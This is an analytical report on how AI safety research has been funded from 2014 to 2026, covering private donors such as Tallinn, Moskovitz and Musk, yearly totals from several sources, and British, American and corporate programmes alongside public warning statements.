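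The terms of the competition make that very unlikely. In *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015*, the Leverhulme Trust asked for bold and "disruptive" thinking on any topic important to contemporary societies, and didn't mention AI. Each British university could make only one bid, so a proposal on AI had to beat other proposals within Cambridge before it could compete with bids from elsewhere. *Picking Winners*, by a research officer at another university, describes ten teams there competing for one place. The officer telephoned the Trust to ask about the phrase "disruptive thinking", and was told it meant something out of the ordinary that would change how people think and work.

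The University of Cambridge (2015) announced on December 3 that it had won the funding for what became the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The other three winners would study forensic science, the design of new materials and climate change. In its newsletter the next month, the Leverhulme Trust (2016) said that the Cambridge center would develop a new interdisciplinary field on the long-term impacts of AI. The Trust called climate change one of humanity's greatest challenges this century, but did not describe AI that way.

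Trinity College's *Pioneering intelligent futures* quotes a more general reason from the Trust's director, Gordon Marshall. He called the four centers a major investment in "discovery-led research" at a time when such funding was under pressure, and a vote of confidence in British researchers. Nothing in these short public statements suggests that the Trust was acting on a fear of superhuman AI, though they don't show what its reviewers said to each other.

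The grant was worth about $15 million, 50% more than Musk's whole pledge. But it was spread over ten years, so it came to about $1.5 million a year, less than the $2 million a year Musk was paying for the first round of grants. A researcher on a two-year grant has to start looking for the next one almost at once. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER and helped write the bid, thought the longer funding would let talented people expect lasting careers in the field.

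The center also had a wider purpose than the institute's program. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, Price describes ten projects, on subjects ranging from aligning AI with human values to AI's effects on democracy and the stories people tell about AI. Counting the whole £10 million as AI safety research would therefore overstate how much went to preventing severe harm from advanced AI.

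### Could Hawking have influenced the Trust?

Hawking spoke at the center's opening in October 2016, ten months after the award, so his speech can't have influenced the decision. His May 2014 article could have, since it appeared seven months before the Trust opened the competition and 19 months before Cambridge announced its win.

CSER, which developed the proposal for the new center, was running well before Hawking's article, so the article did not give the bidders their idea. Price told Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, that CSER began with a taxi ride he shared with Tallinn in Copenhagen in 2011. Price asked Tallinn what he did these days, and Tallinn replied that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to take the risk from AI more seriously.

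Hawking's reputation may have helped indirectly. Price said that CSER had deliberately filled its advisory board with highly respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". A committee that might have dismissed a proposal about superhuman machines would find that harder to do if the university's most famous scientist took the subject seriously. But Hawking had been on the board since 2013, so his support could have had this effect even without the article. Cambridge quoted him when it announced the award, which shows that the university valued his name for publicity, but not that his name influenced the Trust's reviewers.

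The Puerto Rico conference is a more likely influence on the bid's contents. It took place less than four weeks after the competition opened, while universities were working on their proposals. Price, Bostrom, Russell and the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who were to lead the center's work at its four universities, all attended. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, wrote that the center would build on the "Puerto Rico Agenda", and credited Musk's separate donation with giving the whole field a massive boost. He was writing for the Future of Life Institute's website, so he may have been generous toward the institute, but he was in a position to know what had gone into the bid.

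If the warnings helped Cambridge win, they affected what the Trust funded more than how much it spent. The Trust had already decided to pay for new research centers, so without Cambridge's AI bid, it could have given the £10 million to another university for a center on a different subject.

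## What moved the largest private donors?

The largest private donors to AI safety research mostly weren't responding to famous warnings. Jaan Tallinn was giving before Hawking's first article on AI. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give even more. Their advisers changed their minds when they saw how AI researchers reacted to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Annual funding grew from $1.75 million in 2014 to roughly half a billion dollars in 2025, a small fraction of what technology companies spend on building AI.

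### Yearly totals

Nobody has used one method to count the field's funding over the whole period. Seb Farquhar estimated the totals for 2014 to 2017 in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Stephen McAleese added up the grants for 2024 in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The best source for 2025 and 2026 is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a website where people fund charitable projects. The bulletin lists funders separately, so the totals for those two years are sums of its entries.

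| Year | Total | Source | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Farquhar | Spending by groups explicitly working to reduce existential risk from superhuman AI, including company teams |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Farquhar | Same |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Farquhar | Same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | Farquhar | Same |
| 2024 | $111.2 million | McAleese | Grants for reducing risks from advanced AI, including one government program but not companies' in-house research |
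| 2025 | About $566 million | Manifund | Giving by the listed funders, including some work on other catastrophic risks and some double counting |
| 2026 | About $1.85 billion (expected) | Manifund | Same, with several new funders |

Estimates for the years in between are rougher. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put annual spending on reducing risks from AI at $10 million to $50 million.

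These figures don't form a single series, so they don't show, for example, that funding grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total, of which $324 million came from its AI fund and $85 million from a fund that also supports work on other global catastrophes. The $1 billion it plans to give in 2026 is also for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient itself reports a different figure for 2025, $351 million committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building, which means bringing people and institutions into the field.

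The sources also differ on when to count a grant. Farquhar counted money when researchers spent it, while McAleese and Manifund mostly count it when a funder awards it. For the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, Farquhar assumed that the winners spent nothing that year and 37% of the money in 2016. If he had counted all $6.7 million when the institute awarded it, his total would have been about $10 million for 2015 and about $4.1 million for 2016. His totals would have shown a sharp rise and then a sharp fall instead of steady growth, even though the researchers would have done the same work.

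Sources can report very different totals even for the same fund in the same year. McAleese credits the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes most of Tallinn's money, with $13.2 million for AI safety in 2024, out of $19.9 million in grants. The fund's own chart shows $41 million for that year. Some funders publish almost nothing, so Manifund fills the gaps in its grants database with its best guesses.

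Still, differences in scope can't account for all of the growth, because Coefficient's $351 million for 2025 is 200 times what Farquhar found for the whole field in 2014.

### Where the early growth came from

Farquhar found that most of the increase in 2015 came from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, and from the first safety researchers at AI companies. The grants Musk funded contributed nothing to it, partly because Farquhar assumed that the winners spent nothing that year. That assumption is reasonable, because the winners were announced only in July and universities often take months to release grant money.

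The grants mattered much more in 2016. If the winners spent 37% of $6.7 million that year, their spending of about $2.5 million made up three-quarters of the field's growth. Companies also spent more, but their high salaries make the growth look larger than it was. Farquhar assumed that a company researcher cost $300,000 a year, perhaps ten times as much as someone on a small nonprofit grant. On those figures, a researcher who moved from a $30,000 grant to DeepMind would add $270,000 to the field's spending, even if they went on doing the same work.

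### Tallinn

Tallinn has said that Yudkowsky's online essays warning about AI persuaded him in the late 2000s, so the warnings of 2014 can't have caused his concern. Yudkowsky was almost unknown to the general public at the time.

Tallinn has given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. Manifund reports annual totals of $33 million, $41 million and $35 million for 2023 to 2025, then $64 million in 2026. The increase came mostly from Moskovitz, who joined as the fund's second donor and contributed $29 million to its main round in 2026. Tallinn contributed $34 million to that round, so the increase doesn't show that he had grown more alarmed.

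Tallinn's stated priorities are more political than the research Hawking called for. They include speed limits for AI, off-switches, liability laws and certification of data centers. He has also promised at least $5 million toward a prize for AI companies that let their rivals inspect their safety precautions. Research alone would be of little use if companies could ignore it, so these priorities make sense for someone who thinks superhuman AI may come soon.

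### Moskovitz and Tuna

In September 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and then led Open Philanthropy, published *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which explains why he recommended that Moskovitz and Tuna fund work on AI risk. It is the fullest account any major donor's adviser has given, and more believable than most because Karnofsky admits he was wrong.

He first heard the argument in 2007, from people who admired Yudkowsky. He accepted that a very powerful AI might not share human values, but he noticed that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's work. He assumed the experts had strong counterarguments and hadn't bothered to publish them. In 2012 he wrote a long critique of MIRI. It included his best guess at the experts' counterargument, which was that people could build AI as a "tool" that answers questions rather than as an "agent" that pursues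 goals.

Karnofsky began to doubt this explanation after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Many seemed uninterested in the problem or afraid of looking foolish, but didn't seem to have a particular reason for dismissing it. His staff began a short investigation in January 2014, three months before Hawking's article first appeared. By June he was guessing that the field had neglected something useful.

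Karnofsky then made what he called his "most dramatic update", in response to the reception of *Superintelligence*. He had skimmed the book before it came out and found its message very similar to what MIRI had been saying for years without much success, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. But the book received a lot of favorable attention, including from public figures. Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real, the published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky, and he knew of no AI researcher who made the argument about tools that he had made.

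Open Philanthropy paused its investigation when it heard about the Puerto Rico conference, which it hoped would give it a clearer view of the arguments. In March 2015 it called the conference "a major update". Karnofsky did not read the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom, because its wording was so broad. It mattered more to him that, by all the reports he had, the experts at the conference had no devastating reply.

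The book and the conference taught Karnofsky little about the argument itself, which he had known for seven years, but a lot about whether the experts could refute it. Some illustrative numbers show how this can change a skeptic's mind. Suppose he had thought it 80% likely that experts had a strong hidden counterargument. If they had one, there was perhaps a 20% chance that nobody would produce it in response to a widely discussed book. If they didn't, there was a 90% chance of hearing nothing convincing. After the book, the probability of a hidden counterargument falls to

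(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.47.

A conference with the same result lowers it to about 16%. The second step is probably too large, because some people both reacted to the book and attended the conference. But the calculation shows how someone could go from dismissing a risk to funding work on it without hearing a new argument for it.

Famous commentators played a small part in this. They helped bring the book wide attention, which gave critics good reason to speak up. Inside Philanthropy's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave Musk and Hawking more credit, saying their concern had brought the subject to mainstream attention. That is true of the public, but Karnofsky gives far more weight to AI researchers in his account.

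Musk's $10 million gift almost deterred Open Philanthropy, which looks for causes that other donors neglect. In early 2015, Karnofsky worried that the book, the open letter and Musk's money had made AI safety too popular to need help. After a year of studying the grant applications and the rest of the field, he was convinced that there was still plenty of room for more funding. Meanwhile, Musk had turned to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private donor of similar size who focused on these risks.

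Karnofsky had also come to think that powerful AI might arrive sooner. In 2016 he saw at least a 10% chance that AI would bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within twenty years. He thought a catastrophic accident wasn't very likely, since he expected people to take precautions, but that even a small chance justified a lot of work. He also worried about publicity, which he believed had already contributed to inaccurate press stories and might lead to premature regulation.

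Open Philanthropy would probably have funded AI safety eventually even without the famous warnings, because its investigation was already under way and its staff knew many of the people who were worried. But without the book's reception and the conference, Karnofsky might have waited several more years for the experts' counterargument. Tallinn, himself a donor, paid for the conference, so his money helped to persuade Karnofsky, who advised another donor.

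The account explains Karnofsky's recommendation better than it explains why Moskovitz and Tuna accepted it. It also can't explain most of the money, which came much later. By late 2016 Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to work on AI risk, including $5.5 million for Russell's new center at Berkeley. McAleese estimates that Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024. The much larger sums of 2025 and 2026 followed several years of rapid progress in AI, which seems a more likely cause than Hawking's statements in 2014.

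### Musk, Altman and OpenAI

Musk's most consequential donation went to OpenAI, which he, Altman and several others announced in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Their stated aim was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Musk and Altman had already warned publicly about superhuman AI.

A more specific motive appears in emails that became exhibits in Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he argues that the company abandoned its charitable mission. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that nobody could stop people from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. The emails are better evidence of motive than the announcement, because the two men weren't writing for the public. But lawyers on both sides chose which emails to emphasize, and a wish to beat Google could come from ambition as well as fear.

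OpenAI's founders announced pledges of $1 billion. In a 2024 response to Musk's suit, OpenAI said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Together, these come to about a seventh of the announced sum. In emails OpenAI published with its response, Musk urged his colleagues to announce $1 billion because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

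Most of this money wasn't for AI safety research. Farquhar guessed that OpenAI had at most the equivalent of one and a half full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016. At his rate of $300,000 each, they would have cost at most $450,000 a year. OpenAI is the clearest case in which fear of superhuman AI moved a lot of money, but nearly all of it paid for building AI. The founders could answer that having a careful developer lead the field was itself a safety measure, but that is true only if OpenAI was more careful than the company it was racing and didn't make everyone else go faster.

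### Two fortunes from cryptocurrency

Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of Ethereum, made by far the largest gift of the period, at least on paper. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency with a market value of about $665 million. The gift's size owed a lot to luck, because the creators of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu had sent him an enormous quantity of it unasked, and he gave much of it away when its price soared. He also gave MIRI about $4 million that year, which suggests that he cared about AI risk in particular, but neither gift closely followed one of the famous warnings.

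The recipient of such a gift can get far less than its market value, since selling a large amount lowers the price. A reader of McAleese's overview guessed that the institute might get $300 million and give away $30 million a year, but doubted that it would spend so much. Its grants in 2025 did fall well short of that. Manifund lists eight, worth $7.08 million in total, or about 1% of the gift's value in 2021. This figure leaves out what the institute spends on its own campaigns.

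Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, but money it had promised soon disappeared. When he was a student, the philosopher William MacAskill had encouraged him to earn a lot of money and give it away. He was another donor who came to AI safety through effective altruism rather than through Hawking or Musk.

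McAleese estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Many recipients of late grants had to return the money, so McAleese's estimate excludes grants made after the beginning of August. Some organizations had hired people while counting on grants that never arrived or that they might have to pay back. Grants that raise the funding total in one year can therefore leave the field worse off the next.

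### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, funds AI safety through its "AI resilience" program, run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. The program covers defenses against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, so only part of it is AI safety research in Farquhar's sense. The foundation says it has to prepare society for AI's effects, a broader motive than preventing a takeover.

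Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. This is one of the least certain figures in the bulletin. In June the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by November 1 it hadn't published a list of them and had publicly named only three people on the resilience team.

If the foundation spends $250 million, it will have given more to AI resilience in one year than OpenAI received in donations as a young nonprofit. The fears of 2015 that helped create OpenAI would then have led to a large sum for safety, but only because the company became so valuable.

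### Have the warnings won over new donors?

According to an earlier version of the bulletin, from July 2026, the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. AI's growing prominence hadn't yet brought in much money from people newly convinced of the danger. Hinton, Bengio and many others had been warning the public for three years by then, so if famous warnings readily produce donors, some new ones should have appeared.

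Several large gifts became public in or after July, and they mostly support the remark.

| Gift or plan | Size | Was the donor new? |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution | $160 million | No |
| Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research | More than $70 million over two years | No |
| First round of Lightcone Commons | About $45 million | Mostly not; two donors are anonymous |
| Jan Beckers | €50 million over three to seven years | Partly; he began in 2023 |
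| Astralis Foundation | About $100 million planned for 2026 | Unclear; it pools money from many donors |

Lightcone Commons is a new system for advising several donors at once. Tallinn offered its first round $10 million on condition that others matched it, so his offer may have attracted some of the other donations. Its part-time evaluators include Yudkowsky and Soares, who now help decide which projects get money, a more direct influence on funding than their book could have had.

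Beckers, a German technology investor, is the best example of a fairly new donor. He and his sister Lisa founded the Global Technology Risk Foundation in 2023 and committed the €50 million in September 2026. Spread over three to seven years, that comes to between €7 million and €17 million a year. At the launch, Lisa Beckers said the field needed more people and "more independent capital to support them", which points to a shortage of money rather than any particular warning. The foundation began in the year that Hinton left Google, but also only months after ChatGPT had shown millions of people what AI could do, so we can't tell from the date which of these mattered more.

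Astralis may be stronger evidence against the remark. It raises money from "well over a dozen donors across several countries", none of whom dominates, and takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees. By August it had raised more than $60 million in 2026, compared with just over $30 million in its first eighteen months. Some of these donors may well be newly persuaded, but few of their names are public, and Beckers appears on the foundation's website.

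AI companies could soon provide far larger sums. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund. Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) valued the shares at around $70 billion, which implies that Anthropic is worth $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's seven co-founders also say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations.

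It is unknown how much of this will go to AI safety. The Star's *Factbox-Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares* (2026) linked the pledge to a debate about how to share the wealth from AI, which is a different concern from extinction. But even a small share would change the field. If the fund were worth $70 billion, gave away 5% a year and spent a tenth of that on AI safety, it would provide $350 million a year, about as much as Coefficient committed in 2025.

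This money would come from people who were already worried about AI. Dario Amodei was helping to choose AI safety grants in 2015, six years before he co-founded Anthropic. He and his colleagues became rich by building the technology they were worried about. The awkward result is that AI safety funding increasingly depends on how much investors will pay for AI companies, as reflected in the title of Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

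The remark from July therefore still looks mostly right. Public warnings may have led existing donors to give more and brought some of the donors behind Astralis into the field. But nearly all the largest identifiable donors had taken an interest in AI risk years earlier, often because of people they knew.

### Safety giving and spending on AI

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centers, chips and other long-lasting equipment in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. The AI safety funding that Manifund lists for that year adds up to $566 million, or about one dollar for every $720 the four companies spent.

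The ratio seems to be falling. Tom's Hardware expected the four companies' spending to rise 77% in 2026, to $725 billion, while Manifund expected safety giving to more than triple. If both forecasts are right, the companies will spend about $390 for each dollar given to AI safety.

This comparison is rough. Amazon's capital spending also pays for warehouses, and data centers run many things besides advanced AI. The safety total leaves out spending by governments and by the AI companies' own safety teams. McAleese estimated that four AI companies spent about $32 million on safety in 2023, and they probably spend much more now. But even if the true total for 2025 were four times Manifund's total, it would be less than 1% of the capital spending in this comparison.

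Such ratios can't show on their own that the world spends too little on AI safety, though people often use them to argue that it does. Safety researchers don't need to spend as much as builders to do their work well, just as a city may have enough fire inspectors while spending far less on them than on buildings. The important question is whether good safety projects are going without money.

There is some evidence that they are. In 2026 a small program called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for a share of $1 million. According to Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the money covered only 33 projects, at an average of about $30,000 each. If all 33 were among the endorsed applications, funding the other 58 at the same average would have cost less than $2 million, which larger donors should be able to provide easily. It is harder to know whether the field could use another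 billion dollars well, since experienced researchers take years to train and few people can supervise them yet.

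## What have governments and companies funded since the warnings of 2023?

Governments and companies have promised hundreds of millions of dollars for AI safety since 2023, much of it to or through Britain's AI Security Institute. The £100 million taskforce that grew into the institute and a $20 million American research program began before the warnings that people often credit for them, though the warnings probably did change how the British taskforce spent its money. Over the same years, the people issuing warnings began to ask less for research and more for a pause, a ban or legal limits.

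### A request to stop for six months

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories didn't quickly agree to a public and verifiable one. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, so that new systems would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Public funding for safety research was the sixth of seven further requests, after new regulators, the tracking of large computing centers and liability for harm.

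The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total computation that goes into training as a stand-in for a model's power, which nobody can measure before the model exists. A regulator could then compare a planned training run with a fixed limit. But better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation, so a limit that stops dangerous models one year may let them through a few years later.

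The staff also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. But they admitted that the governance measures would "undoubtedly" take longer, so the pause would have ended before the safeguards were ready.

Staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. Musk, Wozniak and Tallinn signed it, as did Raja Chatila, who in 2017 had worried more about companies putting growth first. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatures. Early lists included some people who had never signed, because somebody shared the letter before its release and pranksters added names.

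Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little and wanted an indefinite halt. Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve the problem, and Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. No leading laboratory paused, and a year later *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), by a co-founder of the institute, still described an "out-of-control and unregulated race".

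The organizers nevertheless thought their letter had achieved a great deal. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) said the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and listed what had happened since, including a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. But Hawking had publicly discussed AI risk nine years earlier, and the European Commission had proposed its law in 2021. ChatGPT, released four months before the letter, had also given politicians plenty of reason to hold hearings.

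### Twenty-two words on extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released the second statement of 2023, a single sentence, on May 30. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI (Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Amodei). Nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

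David Krueger, an AI researcher at Cambridge, had suggested keeping the statement to a single sentence so that more people could agree on it. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its introduction to the *Statement on AI Risk* that the statement was also meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A professor who privately fears extinction may keep quiet if she expects her colleagues to laugh, and Hinton's signature gives her a reason to think they won't.

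None of the three company heads had signed the letter calling for a pause, which would have interrupted their work. The extinction statement was much easier for them to sign, because it committed no one in particular to any action. A signatory could favor research grants, strict regulation or a race that the most careful company wins.

Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin also signed the statement, but all three had already given money to the field, so it can't be the reason they started. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared it online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this".

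### Statements and money in order

The table sets the main statements beside the funding that people might connect with them.

| Date | Statement | Money | Funder's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 27, 2023 | | US research program, $20 million (before both 2023 statements) | AI is entering high-stakes settings |
| Mar. 13, 2023 | | UK announces an AI taskforce (before both 2023 statements) | National capability |
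| Mar. 22, 2023 | Pause letter | | |
| Apr. 24, 2023 | | £100 million for the UK taskforce (before the extinction statement) | Growth, national capability, public trust |
| May 30, 2023 | Extinction statement | | |
| Oct. 2023 | | Frontier Model Forum fund, over $10 million | A promise to the White House |
| Nov. 2, 2023 | | UK taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute | To avoid surprise from rapid advances |
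| Dec. 2023 | | OpenAI grants, $10 million | Superhuman AI may come within ten years |
| July 2025 | | UK-led Alignment Project, later over £27 million (before the call for a ban) | To keep advanced AI under control |
| Oct. 2025 | Call for a ban on superintelligence | | |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | | |
| Sept. 2026 | Amodei calls for a slowdown | | |
| Oct. 13, 2026 | | Nvidia computing time, $250 million over five years | Not known |
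| Oct. 2026 | | £120 million more for the UK institute | Protection from AI-enabled threats |
| Nov. 2026 | | US AI Forge program, second round | Not known |
| Nov. 30, 2026 | Altman and Brockman propose limits | | |

The American program and Britain's decision to have a taskforce came before both 2023 statements, so neither statement could have caused them. The dates are much weaker evidence about the later entries, because by autumn 2026 prominent people were issuing warnings so often that almost any grant would have followed one within weeks.

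### The American program that came first

The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals 23 days before the pause letter. It offered $10 million a year for two years, with about nine awards expected each year. The average award would be about $1.1 million, six times the average in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition.

Open Philanthropy gave $5 million of the $20 million. The gift brought in another $15 million if the agency wouldn't have run the program without it, but added only $5 million if the agency would have spent the same amount on similar research anyway. It is unknown which is closer to the truth. Open Philanthropy was already involved before the year's famous statements.

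The agency explained that AI systems were growing quickly, gaining new abilities and moving into settings such as medicine and criminal justice. It wanted systems that could cope with "unknown unknowns", the phrase Thomas Dietterich had used for his 2015 grant, and it worried about systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is Russell's King Midas problem. One of the agency's officials had contacted Russell after the 2015 letter, so that letter may have had some distant influence, but eight years had passed and other researchers had spread the same ideas.

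The rules also made it harder to relabel ordinary research as safety work. Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system and how they would demonstrate it. The agency excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance. For example, increasing the share of road signs that software identifies correctly from 95% to 97% would make it safer, but wouldn't have qualified on its own.

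The National Science Foundation later announced awards under the program in *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies* and called safety "paramount".

### How a British taskforce changed its purpose

Britain's £100 million is a more complicated case, because the warnings came while the government was still deciding what to do with it.

In December 2022 the AI Council, a group of experts who advised the UK government, urged ministers to build national capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots (AI Council, *The UK foundation models opportunity*, 2023). The government then used a review of defense and foreign policy to announce a taskforce for building that capability (techUK, *Government publishes Integrated Review Refresh 2023*, 2023). The review came out on March 13, 2023, nine days before the pause letter (RUSI,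 *How Refreshing?*).

Ministers gave mostly economic reasons for funding the taskforce on April 24. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* said that AI could triple national productivity growth and that Britain needed "sovereign" capability. Ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on AI for public services. They also promised to develop safe and reliable models, largely so that people would trust AI enough to use it.

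Within two months, the emphasis shifted toward safety. On June 18 the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the pause letter, to lead the taskforce. The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, named safety research as a key focus for the coming months, ahead of an international summit on AI safety. In September the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, a minister told the UK Parliament.

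On October 26 Sunak announced that Britain would create the world's first AI Safety Institute. He quoted the whole extinction statement in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He told people not to lose sleep over the risk and said some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that when so many of the biggest AI developers warn of a danger, leaders "have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". No other official explanation links public money so directly to one of the famous statements.

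Sunak may also have quoted the statement to support a decision he made for other reasons. He had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on May 24, six days before it came out, he was about to host the summit, and he expected leadership in AI safety to attract jobs and investment. Still, he cited the statement himself, the taskforce changed direction soon after it appeared, and the man in charge of the taskforce had signed the other warning. Together, these facts are much better evidence of influence than timing alone.

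The taskforce came before the warnings, which probably affected how its £100 million was used more than the amount. In April ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public services, but by October Sunak was calling it more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided. The warnings therefore deserve credit for some of the £100 million, but not all of it. To take invented numbers, if the taskforce would have spent £20 million on safety without the warnings and spent £80 million with them, safety research would have gained £60 million even though the total hadn't changed.

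The UK's AI Safety Institute opened on November 2. According to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute's mission was to prevent "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and it would test new models before and after their release. Sunak lost power in July 2024, but the next government kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute.

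The institute's funding also continued. In June 2025 Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025) reported that the institute would receive £240 million. The science department, DSIT, allotted it £66 million for the 2025–26 financial year and £60 million for each of the next four. The £66 million is about $89 million, roughly fifty times Farquhar's estimate for the entire field in 2014. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the institute also studies many risks other than loss of control.

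Some of the reasons for funding were still economic. When the institute offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each for AI security research, the UK government argued that the work would increase public trust and so help businesses adopt AI.

### What companies have paid for

Companies also began to fund outside researchers in 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed the Frontier Model Forum that July, and in October it launched a safety fund of more than $10 million with help from donors including Tallinn. The Forum said the fund would help its members keep a promise to the White House to make it easier for outsiders to find flaws in their systems. So the most direct cause was government pressure, though the public statements may have added to it.

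Manifund reports that the fund gave most of its grants in 2024 and 2025, announced its last recipients in December 2025 and now seems to be winding down.

In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants, with support from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The grants were for work on aligning superhuman AI, so they were much closer to the research Hawking had wanted. One subject was how a weak supervisor could train a stronger system. Researchers can study this by having a small model label examples, some of them wrongly, and training a larger model on those labels. They then check whether the larger model copies the mistakes or learns the intended task. If it learns the task, people might be able to supervise machines cleverer than themselves in a similar way.

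Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but he had already described the danger in 2015, so the same belief may have led to both his signature and the grants. In July 2023 OpenAI also promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the problem, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. A company can change its priorities quickly, and outside researchers can't hold it to such a promise.

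The UK institute's Alignment Project, which combines public and private money, began in July 2025 with about £15 million and has grown to more than £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud computing business, as well as charities such as Schmidt Sciences. The companies have an interest in the results because they need to control the systems they build. But the institute also tests some of these companies' models, so it will need firm rules to stop its fundraising from affecting its judgments.

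The largest corporate pledge on Manifund's list came in October 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, compared with the roughly $80 million a year that the government had planned for its institute. Computing time is very useful for experiments on large models, which many academics can't afford, but it can't pay researchers' salaries. It may also cost Nvidia much less than $250 million to provide.

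Mercor, which supplies experts to train AI, has a smaller $5 million safety fund with the same complication. The fund can pay for researchers' hours and conference travel, but also for the time of experts from Mercor's own platform. Adding gifts of a company's own services to cash grants makes the field look better funded than it is.

### From research to a ban

The Future of Life Institute asked for research in 2015, a pause in 2023 and a ban in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superhuman AI until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably. More than 134,000 people have signed it, over four times as many as signed the pause letter. The signatures show that the demand is popular, but not how many AI researchers agree with it.

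These requests all respond to the concern that superhuman AI may arrive before the safety research is finished. Money can speed up the research, a pause delays the AI, and a ban with conditions tries to guarantee that the research finishes first, however long it takes. As superhuman AI seemed to come closer, worried people had reason to put less faith in research alone.

The demands of 2026 came from inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, though he doesn't support a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside tests, and let governments block dangerous training. He also suggested that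 companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

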